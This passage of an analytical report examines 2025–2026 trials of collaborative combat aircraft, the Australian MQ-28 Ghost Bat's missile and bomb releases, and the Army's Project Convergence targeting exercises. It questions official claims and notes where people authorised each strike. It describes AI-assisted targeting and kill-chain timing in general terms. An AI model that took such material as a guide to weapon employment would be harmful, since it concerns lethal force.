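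### Both types at Creech

A week after announcing the shot, the Air Force brought both prototypes to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for an exercise that began on 21 July. The Experimental Operations Unit practised Agile Combat Employment, the Air Force's plan to scatter aircraft among many bases. Airmen refuelled the aircraft and loaded an inert AIM-120 onto a YFQ-44A, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026).

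The Air Force announced that the sorties demonstrated "reliability and extended range" but gave no failure rate or distance. It may have better unpublished evidence. Staff from the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which tests new equipment under realistic conditions, watched the exercise. Their commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said such events let them collect data for decisions about fielding CCAs much earlier than the normal process does. Observers from the Dutch air force also attended, as the Netherlands joined the CCA program in October 2025.

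The CCAs shared the airspace around Creech with crewed aircraft. Over the summer, an F-35 also flew in formation with a YFQ-44A, and General Atomics later released a photograph of its aircraft flying beside an F-35 and an F-15E. D'Urso's *FQ-42 Vengeance CCA Flies Alongside F-35 Lightning II* (2026) explains that the CCAs were using their own mission autonomy and the fighters were not giving them tasks, so the aircraft were not working as a team. The flights still gave pilots some experience of flying near the new aircraft, which they will need before they can rely on one in combat.

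The Experimental Operations Unit also works with the Ghost Bat, which is not part of the CCA program. During Valiant Shield, a large exercise in the Pacific in the summer of 2026, it flew a Ghost Bat with an F-15EX fighter. D'Urso's *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together* (2026) reports that the unit also used the Ghost Bat to try out a temporary refuelling and rearming site. The unit can apply what it learns about small bases to the American CCAs.

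### An F-22 pilot gives the orders

The Air Force first tested a pilot and a CCA together in early October 2026. An F-22 pilot gave one YFQ-44A what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives" in flight, and the uncrewed aircraft's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Earlier tests from F-22 and F-35 cockpits had used the older MQ-20 as a stand-in.

Anduril had tested the arrangement in stages before the flight. Engineers first ran the program with a simulated aircraft, which is called software-in-the-loop testing. They then connected real equipment to the simulation, in hardware-in-the-loop testing, which can expose faults in computers and wiring that a software model misses. Finally, they tested it on the aircraft itself. The October flight added a real pilot who was flying a fighter at the same time.

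A pilot gave broad orders from a fighter cockpit, and a prototype of the aircraft the Air Force is buying carried them out. This is the best evidence so far that the basic CCA idea can work. Each earlier test lacked an important part of this: the February software flights had no fighter pilot, the July shot had no fighter, and the surrogate tests had no CCA.

But the Air Force described the orders and tasks only in broad terms. Useful measurements would include how often the YFQ-44A did what the pilot meant, how long each order took to send and carry out, and how much the pilot's own flying suffered. It would be even more useful to have the same F-22 pilot fly a set of missions with and without the CCA, and compare how many enemies were found and how often the team survived. A single demonstration with one CCA cannot show any of this. The YFQ-42A has no equivalent test on record, although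 Helfrich had said in February that an F-22 would fly with one or both types.

### Formation tactics and a second missile

In November, several CCAs flew together under the control of Shield AI's Hivemind and carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. Stassis's *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026) reported this as the first such flight by CCAs.

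Flying several aircraft is a harder test of mission autonomy than flying one. The software has to keep the aircraft apart, divide the search area between them and avoid wasting two missiles on the same target. It also has to handle changes in each aircraft's role. After one aircraft fires, it may turn away to keep its distance from the enemy while another continues to track the target. If the software chose a sensible move for each aircraft separately, both might turn away at once and lose the track.

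The formation flight is therefore a substantial advance on February's test, when Hivemind directed a single aircraft. It shows that the software can carry out group tactics, but not that those tactics win. To show that, the Air Force would need to stage repeated fights against opponents who are free to change their tactics, and record the losses on both sides. The formation flight's result also applies only to Hivemind, not to the rival software from Collins and Anduril.

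The YFQ-42A fired its first missile later that autumn, over the Navy's China Lake range in California. It too launched an AIM-120 at a digital target, according to D'Urso's *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026). As with Anduril's aircraft, earlier flights with inert weapons had tested its handling, its link to the missile and its response to an operator's commands.

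The new element was the YFQ-42A's internal weapons bay. The YFQ-44A has no bay and carries its missiles under the wings, where they reflect radar. Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026) argues that carrying them internally could decide whether an aircraft survives near the front of a fight. That advantage depends on how well the rest of the aircraft avoids detection, and the Air Force has not published radar measurements for either type.

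Launching from a bay is more complicated than launching from a rail because the doors open into fast-moving air and the missile has to clear the aircraft safely. The launch was also a useful check on the autopilot, which had been corrected after an error in the aircraft's weight and balance caused the April crash. Both change the moment an AIM-120, which weighs roughly 160 kilograms, leaves the aircraft.

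### Emerald Flag

The first large test of CCAs with crewed fighters was about to begin in early December. The Air Force had announced in September that its prototypes would join Emerald Flag, an exercise that a test wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida has led since 2020. On 3 December, a spokesperson confirmed that the prototypes had left Creech. Flight trackers had followed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s to Tyndall Air Force Base, near Eglin, according to Trevithick and Altman's *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (2026).

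The journey itself tested the aircraft, since it covered about 1,785 miles (2,870 kilometres) and neither type can refuel in flight. The route also crossed airspace that civilian aircraft use, so the Air Force would have needed special clearances. Trevithick and Altman believe that crewed aircraft accompanied the drones. If so, the flight is better evidence of their range than of their ability to make such a trip unsupervised.

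Emerald Flag focuses on networks and command systems that connect different kinds of aircraft, and often different services. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, said in September that the exercise would be the first live demonstration of a CCA's whole chain of tasks. He said the CCAs would also join older fighters and stealth fighters for the first time in an offensive mission against enemy aircraft, though he expected their part to be small.

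Bartlett hoped that flying together would build trust, but he also had simpler questions, such as whether the radio and the button for designating a target would work. The Air Force had not reported any results by 5 December.

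## What did the Ghost Bat trials show?

In December 2025, an Australian MQ-28A Ghost Bat destroyed a real jet-powered drone with an AIM-120 missile. A Super Hornet fighter tracked the target, and an operator in a radar aircraft gave permission to fire. The shot shows that such a team can complete an attack on a single target when nobody is trying to stop it. Both American CCAs have since fired the same type of missile, but only at digital targets.

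### The 2025 demonstrations

The Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF) prepared for the shot with a series of trials called Capability Demonstration 2025. Until then, the Ghost Bat had flown only at the Woomera range in South Australia. In April 2025 it spent a week at RAAF Base Tindal, a main operating base in the Northern Territory. The Aviationist (2025) reported that images from the exercise showed it with a crewed F-35A and an MQ-4C Triton, a large uncrewed patrol aircraft.

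The most informative trial of human command took place back at Woomera. A single operator aboard an airborne E-7A Wedgetail, the RAAF's radar aircraft, directed three Ghost Bats on a mission against an airborne target. According to Boeing (2025), two of the Ghost Bats were real aircraft and the third was digital. The Australian Government mentioned only the two real ones. Boeing and the government both referred to "an airborne target", but The Aviationist described the target as simulated.

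A digital aircraft gives the operator another aircraft to manage, so it is an inexpensive way to test whether one person can direct three. It cannot test whether a third radio link would work reliably or whether three real aircraft would stay safely apart. Neither Boeing nor the government published any measure of the operator's workload.

The RAAF had asked for proof that the Ghost Bat could contribute to the first four steps of the engagement chain: find, fix, track and target. Boeing (2025) announced in September that the trials had provided that proof and finished in early June, four months ahead of schedule. Several Ghost Bats had also combined their sensor data and sent the result to a crewed aircraft. By then the type had completed 150 hours of flight testing and more than 20,000 hours of virtual testing. Simulation lets engineers repeat a tactic thousands of times, but an error in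 the simulation can affect every run. Testing the last two steps, engage and assess, still required a live weapon.

### The shot at Woomera

The RAAF fired the missile on 8 December, during Trial Kareela 25-4, which ran from 17 November to 12 December, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025). The Ghost Bat carried one AIM-120 on a pylon under its fuselage, because the test aircraft have no internal weapons bay. Sergeant James Howitt, who helped load the missile, told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that the Ghost Bat sits much lower than a Super Hornet, so his team had to develop new lifting procedures. He was also used to doing the checks with a pilot in the cockpit.

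The engagement can be reconstructed from a statement by Boeing (2025) and Air Marshal Chappell's description at the Australian Government press conference the next day.

1. The Ghost Bat, an E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet took off from separate locations.
2. An operator aboard the E-7A took "custodianship" of the Ghost Bat in the air, which meant responsibility for its safety and for overseeing the engagement.
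3. The Super Hornet joined the Ghost Bat in a combat formation and provided sensor coverage.
4. The Super Hornet identified and tracked the target. It handed the target over to the E-7A, and all three aircraft shared the data.
5. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position for the shot.
6. The E-7A operator authorised the Ghost Bat to engage.
7. The Ghost Bat released the AIM-120, which fell clear before its motor lit and then destroyed the target, a Phoenix jet drone launched from the ground.

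| Role | Who held it | Missing from the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | F/A-18F Super Hornet | Whether another aircraft detected the target first |
| Commander | Operator aboard the E-7A | The exact commands and how long they took |
| Shooter | Ghost Bat | Whether its own sensors also followed the target |
| Target | Phoenix drone | Its speed, its manoeuvres and its distance at launch |

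The Ghost Bat's own sensors may have contributed little to the missile shot. The War Zone's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* pointed out that photographs from the trial do not show the infrared sensor that some Ghost Bats carry in the nose. The aircraft had a type of nose cover that can house a radar, but nobody has confirmed that one was inside. Defense-Aerospace (2025) noted that Boeing and the government had not disclosed which data links or sensor chain were used in the last moments before launch. It is therefore unclear whose measurements guided the missile until its own radar took over.

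The official video does not show the missile striking the drone. The minister and the Chief of Air Force both publicly announced the hit, so there is little reason to doubt it, but outsiders cannot judge how close the missile came or how the target was flying.

### How autonomous was it?

Boeing called the shot an "autonomous weapon engagement" and wrote of the Ghost Bat's "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities". The Defence Department emphasised the team more, describing the aircraft as a loyal wingman to the E-7A. The Australian Government's ministerial announcement described it as a loyal wingman to both the E-7A and the Super Hornet.

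These descriptions are compatible if "autonomous" refers to how the Ghost Bat flew and positioned itself. In Boeing's own list of events, the Super Hornet identified the target and a person in the E-7A authorised the shot. But someone who read only Boeing's headline points could easily believe that the Ghost Bat had found an enemy and decided to shoot it. "End-to-end" fairly describes what the three aircraft did together, which is how Amy List, who runs Boeing's Australian defence business, used the term at the press conference.

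Boeing and the department also made different claims about being first. List said no autonomous aircraft had previously completed an air-to-air engagement with an AIM-120, while the department called the Ghost Bat "one of the first" collaborative combat aircraft to hit an aerial target with a live weapon. Both can be right, because Turkey's Kizilelma had destroyed a target drone with a Turkish missile about a week earlier, at the end of November.

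The date of the shot can also cause confusion, because Boeing's statement is dated 9 December but does not give the day of the shot, and the department's article appeared on 12 December. Conroy and Chappell both said on 9 December that it had happened "yesterday", and *Australia announces new funding for MQ-28A after live-fire test* (Kadidal, 2025) also places it a day before the funding announcement.

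### What the shot tested

The hardest thing the team demonstrated was probably passing a track from one aircraft to another accurately enough for a missile to use. Each aircraft measures the target from its own position, and any error in that position shifts the target on everyone else's display. The data also ages on the way. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers half a kilometre in two seconds. Software can correct for most of this by assuming that the target keeps going straight, but the correction fails if the target turns:

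*error ≈ ½ × sideways acceleration × delay²*

If the target makes a hard 5 g turn, a two-second delay leaves an error of about 100 metres in its predicted position, and a four-second delay leaves one of nearly 400 metres. An AIM-120 can correct some of this error with its own radar, which had a real aircraft to find at Woomera.

The trial also showed that the sensor, the commander and the shooter can be three different aircraft. This is useful because a radar gives away the position of the aircraft using it. If a Super Hornet searches for the target, a Ghost Bat can approach with its own radar off, and the E-7A can stay far behind both. A fighter crew could also use missiles carried by another aircraft.

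But splitting the roles makes the team depend on its communication links. A lone fighter can find a target and shoot at it without talking to anyone, while the Ghost Bat needed the Super Hornet's track and the E-7A's permission. If each link worked 90 percent of the time, and they failed independently, both would be available only 81 percent of the time. Neither Boeing nor the RAAF reported any jamming during the trial, so the shot is not evidence of how the team would have coped with losing a link.

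The event fell short of the "full combat replication test" Chappell called it, because the team faced a single target, the Phoenix, which could not shoot back. With several targets, the team would have had to keep track of the rest while the first missile was in flight. An armed opponent might have attacked the E-7A, whose loss would have removed the person authorised to approve the shot.

The announcements don't establish that the arrangement would have protected the Super Hornet's crew either. Official photographs show the fighter close to the Ghost Bat, though they may come from another part of the flight, and a combat formation can be widely spaced. Boeing did not say how far apart the two were at launch. If both aircraft were about equally close to the target, the Super Hornet's crew would have faced much the same danger as if they had fired the missile themselves. One hit on one cooperative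 target is also far too little to estimate how often such a team would succeed.

### Nine months of preparation

Wing Commander Phillip Parsons, who commanded the detachment, said the team took the shot "from idea to execution in just nine months". Boeing said developing, integrating and testing the hardware and software took under eight months. The two figures are consistent if the first few weeks were spent on planning. A Boeing executive, Steve Parker, had announced the plan at an Australian air show in March 2025.

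Nine months is quick, but the team was adding a well-known missile to an aircraft that had been flying since 2021. The team also had help from the US Navy and Air Force, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Raytheon, which makes the AIM-120. Anduril's YFQ-44A went from its first flight to its first missile in about the same time.

### California and the Pacific in 2026

Much of the testing in 2026 was about operating the Ghost Bat outside Australia. In May, Boeing announced three flights over the Pacific from the US Navy's base at Point Mugu, California. According to *MQ-28 logs first international flights in allied airspace* (Dukes, 2026), the company wanted to show that it could deploy the aircraft quickly to an ally's base and to attract foreign buyers.

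The same aircraft then went to Valiant Shield, a large Pacific exercise, where it flew with an American F-15EX. The US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit ran the Ghost Bat's part of the exercise while Australian aviators observed. Forces from Japan, Canada and New Zealand also took part, giving three more governments a closer look at an aircraft Boeing wants to export. Newdick (2026) reported in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drone Debuts In Large-Force Combat Exercise In The Pacific* that Boeing had already named Japan as a possible customer.

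The Ghost Bat flew from Rota, a small island north of Guam, over 11 days. The unit wanted to learn what it takes to deploy and sustain such aircraft at a basic airfield, according to *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026* (Tran, 2026). Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel White, whose airmen supported the operation, said the ground control unit needed electricity, the generators needed fuel, and the operators needed communications to plan their missions. An air force that removes the pilot from the aircraft must therefore still protect equipment and people on the ground, and an enemy could stop the sorties by attacking the generators.

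There is less evidence about teamwork. Before the exercise, Pacific Air Forces announced in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* (2026) that the Ghost Bat would fly both defensive and offensive missions against enemy aircraft. Afterwards, the command released photographs of the flight with the F-15EX, but Kadidal (2026) noted in *Ghost Bat conducts MUM-T flight with F-15EX* that it did not specify what the two aircraft had done. Boeing has said that the F-15EX's software can control uncrewed aircraft, but D'Urso could not establish whether the crew controlled the Ghost Bat during this flight.

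In a statement published in Joint Forces News' *Boeing MQ-28 Participates in VALIANT SHIELD 2026* (2026), Boeing listed eight types of crewed aircraft that took part alongside the Ghost Bat, including F-35s, radar aircraft and a rescue tanker. Taking part in the same exercise doesn't show that the Ghost Bat took orders from those crews or shared a track with them. The commander of Pacific Air Forces was "impressed" with the program, according to DefenseScoop's *After Valiant Shield exercise, PACAF commander says he’s ‘impressed’ with Australia’s Ghost* (2026). Tran's account mentions "both successes and failures" but would have been more informative if it had described any of the failures.

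### The first bomb

Boeing announced on 1 December 2026 that a Ghost Bat had released a GBU-39 Small Diameter Bomb against a ground target at Point Mugu. The aircraft flew itself to a release position while trying to limit its exposure to simulated threats. A Boeing operator at a ground station then authorised the attack, and the aircraft dropped the bomb and landed by itself. Newdick and Rogoway (2026) reported in *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* that the company's video showed technicians loading an inert bomb, and that Boeing had not disclosed the date, target type or release conditions.

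Judging by the account of the missile shot, the mission autonomy appears to have had a harder task in this test, because the software had to weigh threats when choosing its path. The threats were simulated, however, and Boeing did not say how many there were or whether they moved. The team had less to do than in the missile shot. A company employee on the ground gave the approval, and the only crewed aircraft mentioned is a Super Hornet that followed as a safety observer. The bomb steers to fixed coordinates, so no other aircraft had to supply a constantly updated track.

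The Ghost Bat carried the bomb on the same external attachment point as the missile. Boeing now indicates that the Block 3 will carry two AIM-120s or four of these bombs internally, twice the load reported in June. The Ghost Bat has not yet released a weapon from an internal bay, something the YFQ-42A did in November.

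## What did the Army measure at Project Convergence?

The best-known result of Project Convergence concerns the sensor-to-shooter time, which runs from collecting data on a target to ordering a weapon to engage it. In 2020, US Army officials said that artificial intelligence and a faster network had cut this time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. In later exercises, soldiers fought mock battles alongside armed ground robots and small drones. The Army has published no comparable figures for those mixed units, so the evidence about them comes mostly from the impressions of officials and participating soldiers.

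### How FIRESTORM passed a target to a gun

The first exercise ran from 11 August to 18 September 2020 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, and the Army followed it with demonstrations for senior officers on 21 and 23 September. An Army leader later recalled in CSIS's *Project Convergence* that the exercise involved about 30 technologies and focused on the single problem of how to shorten the time between seeing a target and firing at it.

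C4ISRNET described one demonstration from start to finish:

1. Satellites in low orbit photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington State.
2. Prometheus, an AI program still in development, combined the sensor data and picked out likely targets.
3. The targets appeared on a digital map that also showed friendly forces.
4. A second program, FIRESTORM, weighed the terrain, the distance, the available weapons and the other threats, and recommended a long-range howitzer.
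5. Operators approved the recommendation.
6. The howitzer fired at the target, 40 kilometres away.

FIRESTORM (FIRES Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations) pairs targets with weapons. Suppose a howitzer can reach both a distant rocket launcher and a nearby truck, while a mortar can reach only the truck. If the howitzer crew fires at the truck because they see it first, nobody is left to attack the launcher. Software that assigns weapons to both targets together can avoid that mistake. It can also stop two crews from firing at the same target, a conflict that operators otherwise have to sort out by phone.

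Drones also supplied target information. A Gray Eagle, a large Army drone similar to the Reaper, carried software that recognised targets in its own sensor data, so it did not have to send all the raw data to a command post. According to Roque's *Unmanned-Unmanned teaming*, smaller drones released in flight passed target information to other drones such as the Gray Eagle.

A person approved each attack, but the form of the check depended on the weapon. Artillery crews never see their targets, so somebody had to confirm that the detected forces were hostile before the guns fired. FIRESTORM could also swing a truck's roof-mounted gun towards a target, but a soldier then looked through the sights and pulled the trigger. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the exercise, told Breaking Defense (*A Slew To A Kill*, 2020) that letting the AI fire the weapon was "nowhere on the scope".

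The soldier at the gun had a better chance of catching an error than an operator approving an artillery strike, because the gun's sights gave an independent view of the target. The operator depended more on what the software had already selected. Operators could call up images and live video, and in some engagements they sent a drone to check what Prometheus had found. This was sensible, since an Army official at Yuma said Prometheus's accuracy was still improving.

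### Twenty minutes to twenty seconds

The 20-second figure began as a goal. Before the demonstrations, the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* reported that a run from satellite to howitzer would count as a success if it took less than 20 seconds. General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, then said the Army was having "some success" at that speed, according to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*. Another U.S. Army article gave the new time as 32 seconds. The accounts also differ on when the clock started and stopped.

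| Account | Clock starts | Clock stops | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ISRNET, citing officials | A sensor collects the data | A weapon receives the order to engage | 20 seconds |
| Murray, in Breaking Defense | A satellite or drone detects the target | The artillery fires | Under 20 seconds |
| U.S. Army article | Not stated | Information gets back to the soldier | 32 seconds |
| Army leader at CSIS | Somebody sees the target | Rounds land on the target | Not stated |

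The 20 seconds cannot have included the shell's flight in the 40-kilometre shot. Even at an average of 1,000 metres per second, which is faster than a howitzer shell travels over that distance, the shell would have taken 40 seconds to arrive. C4ISRNET reported that the steps from identifying the target to sending the order took less time than the shell's flight. The 20 seconds also excluded the wait for a satellite to come overhead and the last step of the engagement chain, checking whether the shot had worked.

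A Stars and Stripes reporter who covered the demonstrations described a run in which a satellite detected an object, FIRESTORM classified it as an enemy air defence weapon, a commander decided to strike, and soldiers fired a howitzer, all in less than a minute. This is the most informative timing because it includes both the human decision and the shot, but it comes from only one run against a mock target.

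Twenty seconds was probably close to the best case. Developers told Fox News that the process took as little as 20 seconds "in some cases", and C4ISRNET noted that the time depended on network quality and the number of relays the data passed through. Coffman said during the exercise that his team was still collecting data to get "an exact number". None of these accounts gives the number of runs, the average time, or the basis for the 20 minutes the Army used for comparison.

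They also don't show how much of the time human approval took. Douglas Matty, an Army official working on AI, told Breaking Defense (2021) that a person in the loop was "not a huge time sink". He said the mission had gone faster when the software held back doubtful detections, because the operator had fewer false alarms to check. That is plausible, but he gave no figures. A ten-second check takes up less than 1 percent of a 20-minute process but half of a 20-second one, so a delay that hardly mattered in the old process could be the largest part of the new one.

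### Misfires and a network that could not grow

Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* reported one attack that succeeded and another that failed. In the first, a howitzer hit a rocket launcher about 56 kilometres away. In the second, one Gray Eagle drone sent target data to another, which was supposed to hit the target with a small guided bomb, but the drones lost their communication link and the bomb missed.

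Roque watched the demonstration on 23 September and described "multiple misfires" in *Lessons learned*. She judged that the Army had "seemingly achieved" its 20-second goal, although the events were sometimes hard to follow. As the failures continued, people at the base began to ask whether the network was to blame. The Army's own news service also acknowledged misses in *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (Lacdan, 2020). Neither account gives the number of shots or hits, so it is impossible to calculate a success rate from them.

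A fast process can tolerate some failures. If each attempt took 20 seconds and half failed at random, the operators would spend an average of 40 seconds issuing orders for each success, still far less than 20 minutes. But someone has to notice each miss before ordering another shot, and by then the target may have moved. The failures also may not be random. If the network is down, the second attempt will fail for the same reason as the first.

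The Army had built a special network for the exercise. Coffman said it was "not going to be sufficient to scale", meaning it could not serve a much larger force. He also said passing satellite data to weapons had taken weeks of hard coding, and Murray described people rewriting software every night to fix problems. A unit arriving somewhere new might therefore need weeks of preparation before it could attack a target in 20 seconds. General Joseph Martin, then the Army's second-ranking officer, told Stars and Stripes the technology was not yet mature enough to start a formal program.

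The Army broadened the exercises in 2021, testing seven types of mission, according to The National Interest's *The Army Has Perfected New War Tactics During Its ‘Campaign of Learning’* (2021). In 2022, FIRESTORM's developers were connecting it to about 20 technologies. They told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the system would not interfere when a tank commander saw a target and chose to fire.

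At the Capstone 4 exercise in 2024, Alex Miller, an adviser to the Army's chief of staff, said data was reaching weapons crews two orders of magnitude faster than at the first Project Convergence, according to Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024). A hundredfold improvement on 20 seconds would be a fifth of a second, too short for anyone to approve a target. Miller was probably comparing a different process, because he said some steps had fallen from minutes to seconds.

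He credited part of the improvement to simpler procedures. The Army had stopped over-classifying some information, which let that information reach allies and other services without a person forwarding it. A shared task board also replaced some of the PowerPoint slides that staff had used to pass targets around. These changes make it hard to tell how much of the gain came from AI.

### A platoon of soldiers and robots

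Capstone 4 also tested how infantry could fight alongside machines. The Army had begun forming its first robotics platoon in September 2023, in an infantry company in Georgia that specialises in experiments. In March 2024, the platoon took part in mock battles and a live-fire exercise at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. It had 18 soldiers, all infantry (Young and Winstead, *Human-Machine Integration*, 2025).

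| Part of the platoon | Soldiers | Machines | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 4 | Machines of the other two sections | Decide where the machines go |
| Air section | 5 | Reconnaissance drone, armed drone, loitering munitions | Search routes, attack targets, check damage |
| Ground section | 9 | Three armed robots, two robotic dogs, two small drones | Meet the enemy first, give covering fire, search buildings |

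A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that can circle until its operator chooses a target and then dive into it. The armed ground robots, called ORIGIN, were converted load carriers with machine guns. Each needed one soldier to operate the vehicle and another to fire the gun, so three robots occupied six of the nine soldiers in the ground section.

Two soldiers per gun is about as many as an ordinary machine-gun team, which has two or three. The robot's advantage is that its crew can stay farther from the enemy. Miller told Defense News that the Army wanted to use robots without taking any riflemen out of the fight to control them. The experimental platoon had not achieved this, although any unit of that size would need some soldiers to lead and supply it.

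Drones went first, searching the route and attacking what they could. Ground robots then advanced in front of the soldiers to draw the enemy's first shots. Army leaders call this "no blood for first contact". Robotic dogs searched buildings, but their operators sometimes moved with the first squad going inside. The dog could then show what was behind a wall or up a flight of stairs, though its operator still shared most of the squad's danger.

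Young and Winstead report that the air section had "tremendous success" and destroyed whole enemy platoons before soldiers fired a shot. This is an impression, because they do not say how many battles the platoon fought, how many machines it lost or how an ordinary platoon did against the same opponent. They do give rough training times, reporting that soldiers became proficient with the equipment in a week and mastered it, including troubleshooting, in about two.

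Their account is more specific about the problems. Soldiers following the robots often fired too early, revealing their own positions before the robots could draw the enemy's fire. The ground robots could operate only a limited distance from their controllers unless a drone relayed the signal, and commanders had to plan around the robots' batteries. The ORIGINs could not move with their camera masts raised or their tethered drones in the air, so other soldiers had to fly small drones to check ground the robots could not see.

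Soldiers used the platoon's equipment in a demonstration attack on a village, which a Defense News reporter attended. A large drone dropped three mortar rounds on a roof and small camera robots on the ground. Armed robots fired on enemy positions while soldiers moved in, and a robotic dog gave soldiers at a distance another view. Another robot launched an explosive line meant to clear a path through a minefield, but it did not detonate.

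The Army also jammed itself, and a friendly drone swarm fell out of the sky. Miller said the team fixed the problem by turning on a feature that managed the Wi-Fi traffic better. Adding machines can make a team less reliable if they compete for the same radio frequencies. The Army still asked for $33 million in fiscal 2025 to begin equipping infantry and armoured units with robots.

### Robots at the front in Capstone 5

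Capstone 5 took place from 10 March to 18 April 2025, according to NTSA, a training and simulation trade association. In its California scenario, American and allied forces had to retake Fort Irwin from an enemy. Enoch and Miller (2025) report in *Project Convergence Capstone 5 experiments at NTC* that more than 6,000 people took part in the whole experiment.

Mixed units of soldiers and robots helped the 1st Armored Division break through the enemy's obstacles. Enoch and Miller call the use of these units, together with artillery and command systems, "crucial to survivability and lethality". To support that claim, the Army would need to compare losses in attacks with and without robots, but the article gives no loss figures.

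Robotic vehicles led the assault onto the base after other forces had knocked out the enemy's defences, according to Defense One's *Army’s latest networked-warfare experiment ‘took back’ Fort Irwin*. This was probably easier than attacking while the defences still worked. Such vehicles were not yet regular Army equipment. Lieutenant General David Hodne said that "in every case, we find more use cases for robots" but that the Army still had to work out which gave the best return.

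The clearest example of a machine working from a general order was a small reconnaissance drone. It took off, flew to an area, searched it and sent back possible targets without further human input, as program leader Mathew Wilson explained in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025). The possible targets appeared on a phone app that soldiers already used, and a soldier could then choose which one to propose for an attack.

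The drone did much of the "find" and "track" work, and the soldier decided what to do about the result. Without this software, someone has to watch the drone's video for targets, sometimes for long periods. Sergeant Brian Ward, a squad leader who tried the system, called it a "game changer", and Wilson said automatic detection was "a huge hit".

Both comments are useful feedback from the test, but neither measures accuracy. For that, the Army would need to report what share of the real targets the drone found and how many false alarms it raised, compared with a soldier watching the same video. If a drone found every vehicle but also flagged dozens of rocks, the soldier would still have the tedious work of checking the false alarms.

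### Drones in the desert at Capstone 6

Capstone 6, in July 2026, was the largest of the exercises, with over 9,700 participants. It lasted ten days and mainly tested NGC2, the Army's new command network. The Army allowed more "free play" than in earlier, tightly controlled experiments, according to *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (Borgeson, 2026). The 4th Infantry Division fought Fort Irwin's resident opposing force, which plays the enemy full-time.

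DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) gives the fullest account of soldiers working with drones, based on a reporter's four days at the exercise. First Lieutenant Nicholas LeClair's scout platoon had lost two of its armoured vehicles in the mock battle and was hiding in a valley with one left. The scouts set up a drone and used it to "destroy" passing enemy vehicles without showing themselves. Other scouts said they used one drone to find a target and another to strike it, and that they had to leave their vehicles less often.

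Captain Dominic Sparkling's unit had 11 drones, including three linked by swarm software so one operator could fly them all. He said this freed other soldiers for different work. That suggests progress since Capstone 4, when each ground robot needed two people, though flying over open desert is easier for software than driving across it. DefenseScoop gives no measure of how well the operator controlled the three drones, or what happened when more than one needed attention.

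The military required a person to take part in each AI-assisted decision by the Bolt-M, an exploding drone made by Anduril. The soldiers thought more about whether they could recognise what was on the screen than about that rule. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew the Bolt-M, wanted better cameras for judging targets. He also had to decide whether a target justified using the drone, since a Bolt-M used on a few soldiers would not be available if an armoured vehicle appeared later.

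The drones also caused problems for the scouts. On the first day, one team tried to carry a drone case and 11 batteries up to an observation post. "Everyone was drained," said Specialist Christopher Frank, and the team cut the load to two batteries. Some drones overheated. Ridges blocked signals, and to restore a connection, scouts sometimes had to move an antenna uphill, which could reveal their position. The opposing force's jammers also disrupted the video until the scouts flew the drones higher.

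Bennett had flown the Bolt-M less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles (19 kilometres). Soldiers had to share the airspace and chose shorter flights to get more practice, so this does not prove that the advertised range is wrong. A spokesperson for Teledyne, which makes another of the drones, disputed one soldier's report of a 30-second delay and complained that operators had received very little training. The exercise kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without their help. That made the test more realistic, but it was also harder to tell operator errors from equipment faults.

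British troops used eight remotely operated ground robots for reconnaissance, resupply and casualty evacuation. Their manufacturer, ARX Robotics, told Army Technology that the robots completed every scenario. The account does not include the number of operators or how often the robots needed help.

It is also unclear to what extent the American drones were connected to NGC2, the network the exercise was meant to test. Anduril said its Bolt-M was connected. But none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said their drones were on the network, and some did not know. If the drones were not connected, a scout who found a target would have had to report it another way, and the speed of NGC2 would be a poor measure of the speed of the whole attack.

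More than 100 assessors gathered numerical data and soldiers' comments, according to the U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. The Army Test and Evaluation Command combined soldiers' reports with network data, so its staff could check a complaint about a faulty application against the digital logs. Its evaluation focused on NGC2, although assessors also recorded feedback on the drones.

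The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) reports that NGC2 has shortened the "digital kill chain", the electronic part of finding and attacking a target, but gives no times. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division, called it "functional but not optimized". Nearly two weeks after the exercise ended, the test command told DefenseScoop that it was still working on the results and had nothing to share.

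## Who decides to fire, and at what point?

In all three programs, a person decides whether an attack goes ahead. The programs differ in how much that person knows about the target and in how much the machines do after the decision. The table compares the first CCA missile shot in July 2026, the Ghost Bat's shot in December 2025 and the howitzer demonstration at the first Project Convergence in 2020.

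| Step | CCA | Ghost Bat | Project Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Not disclosed; the target was only data | Not disclosed which aircraft detected the drone first | Satellites and software search; people watch |
| Fix | Not disclosed | Super Hornet and its crew identify the drone | Software proposes targets; operators can check the images |
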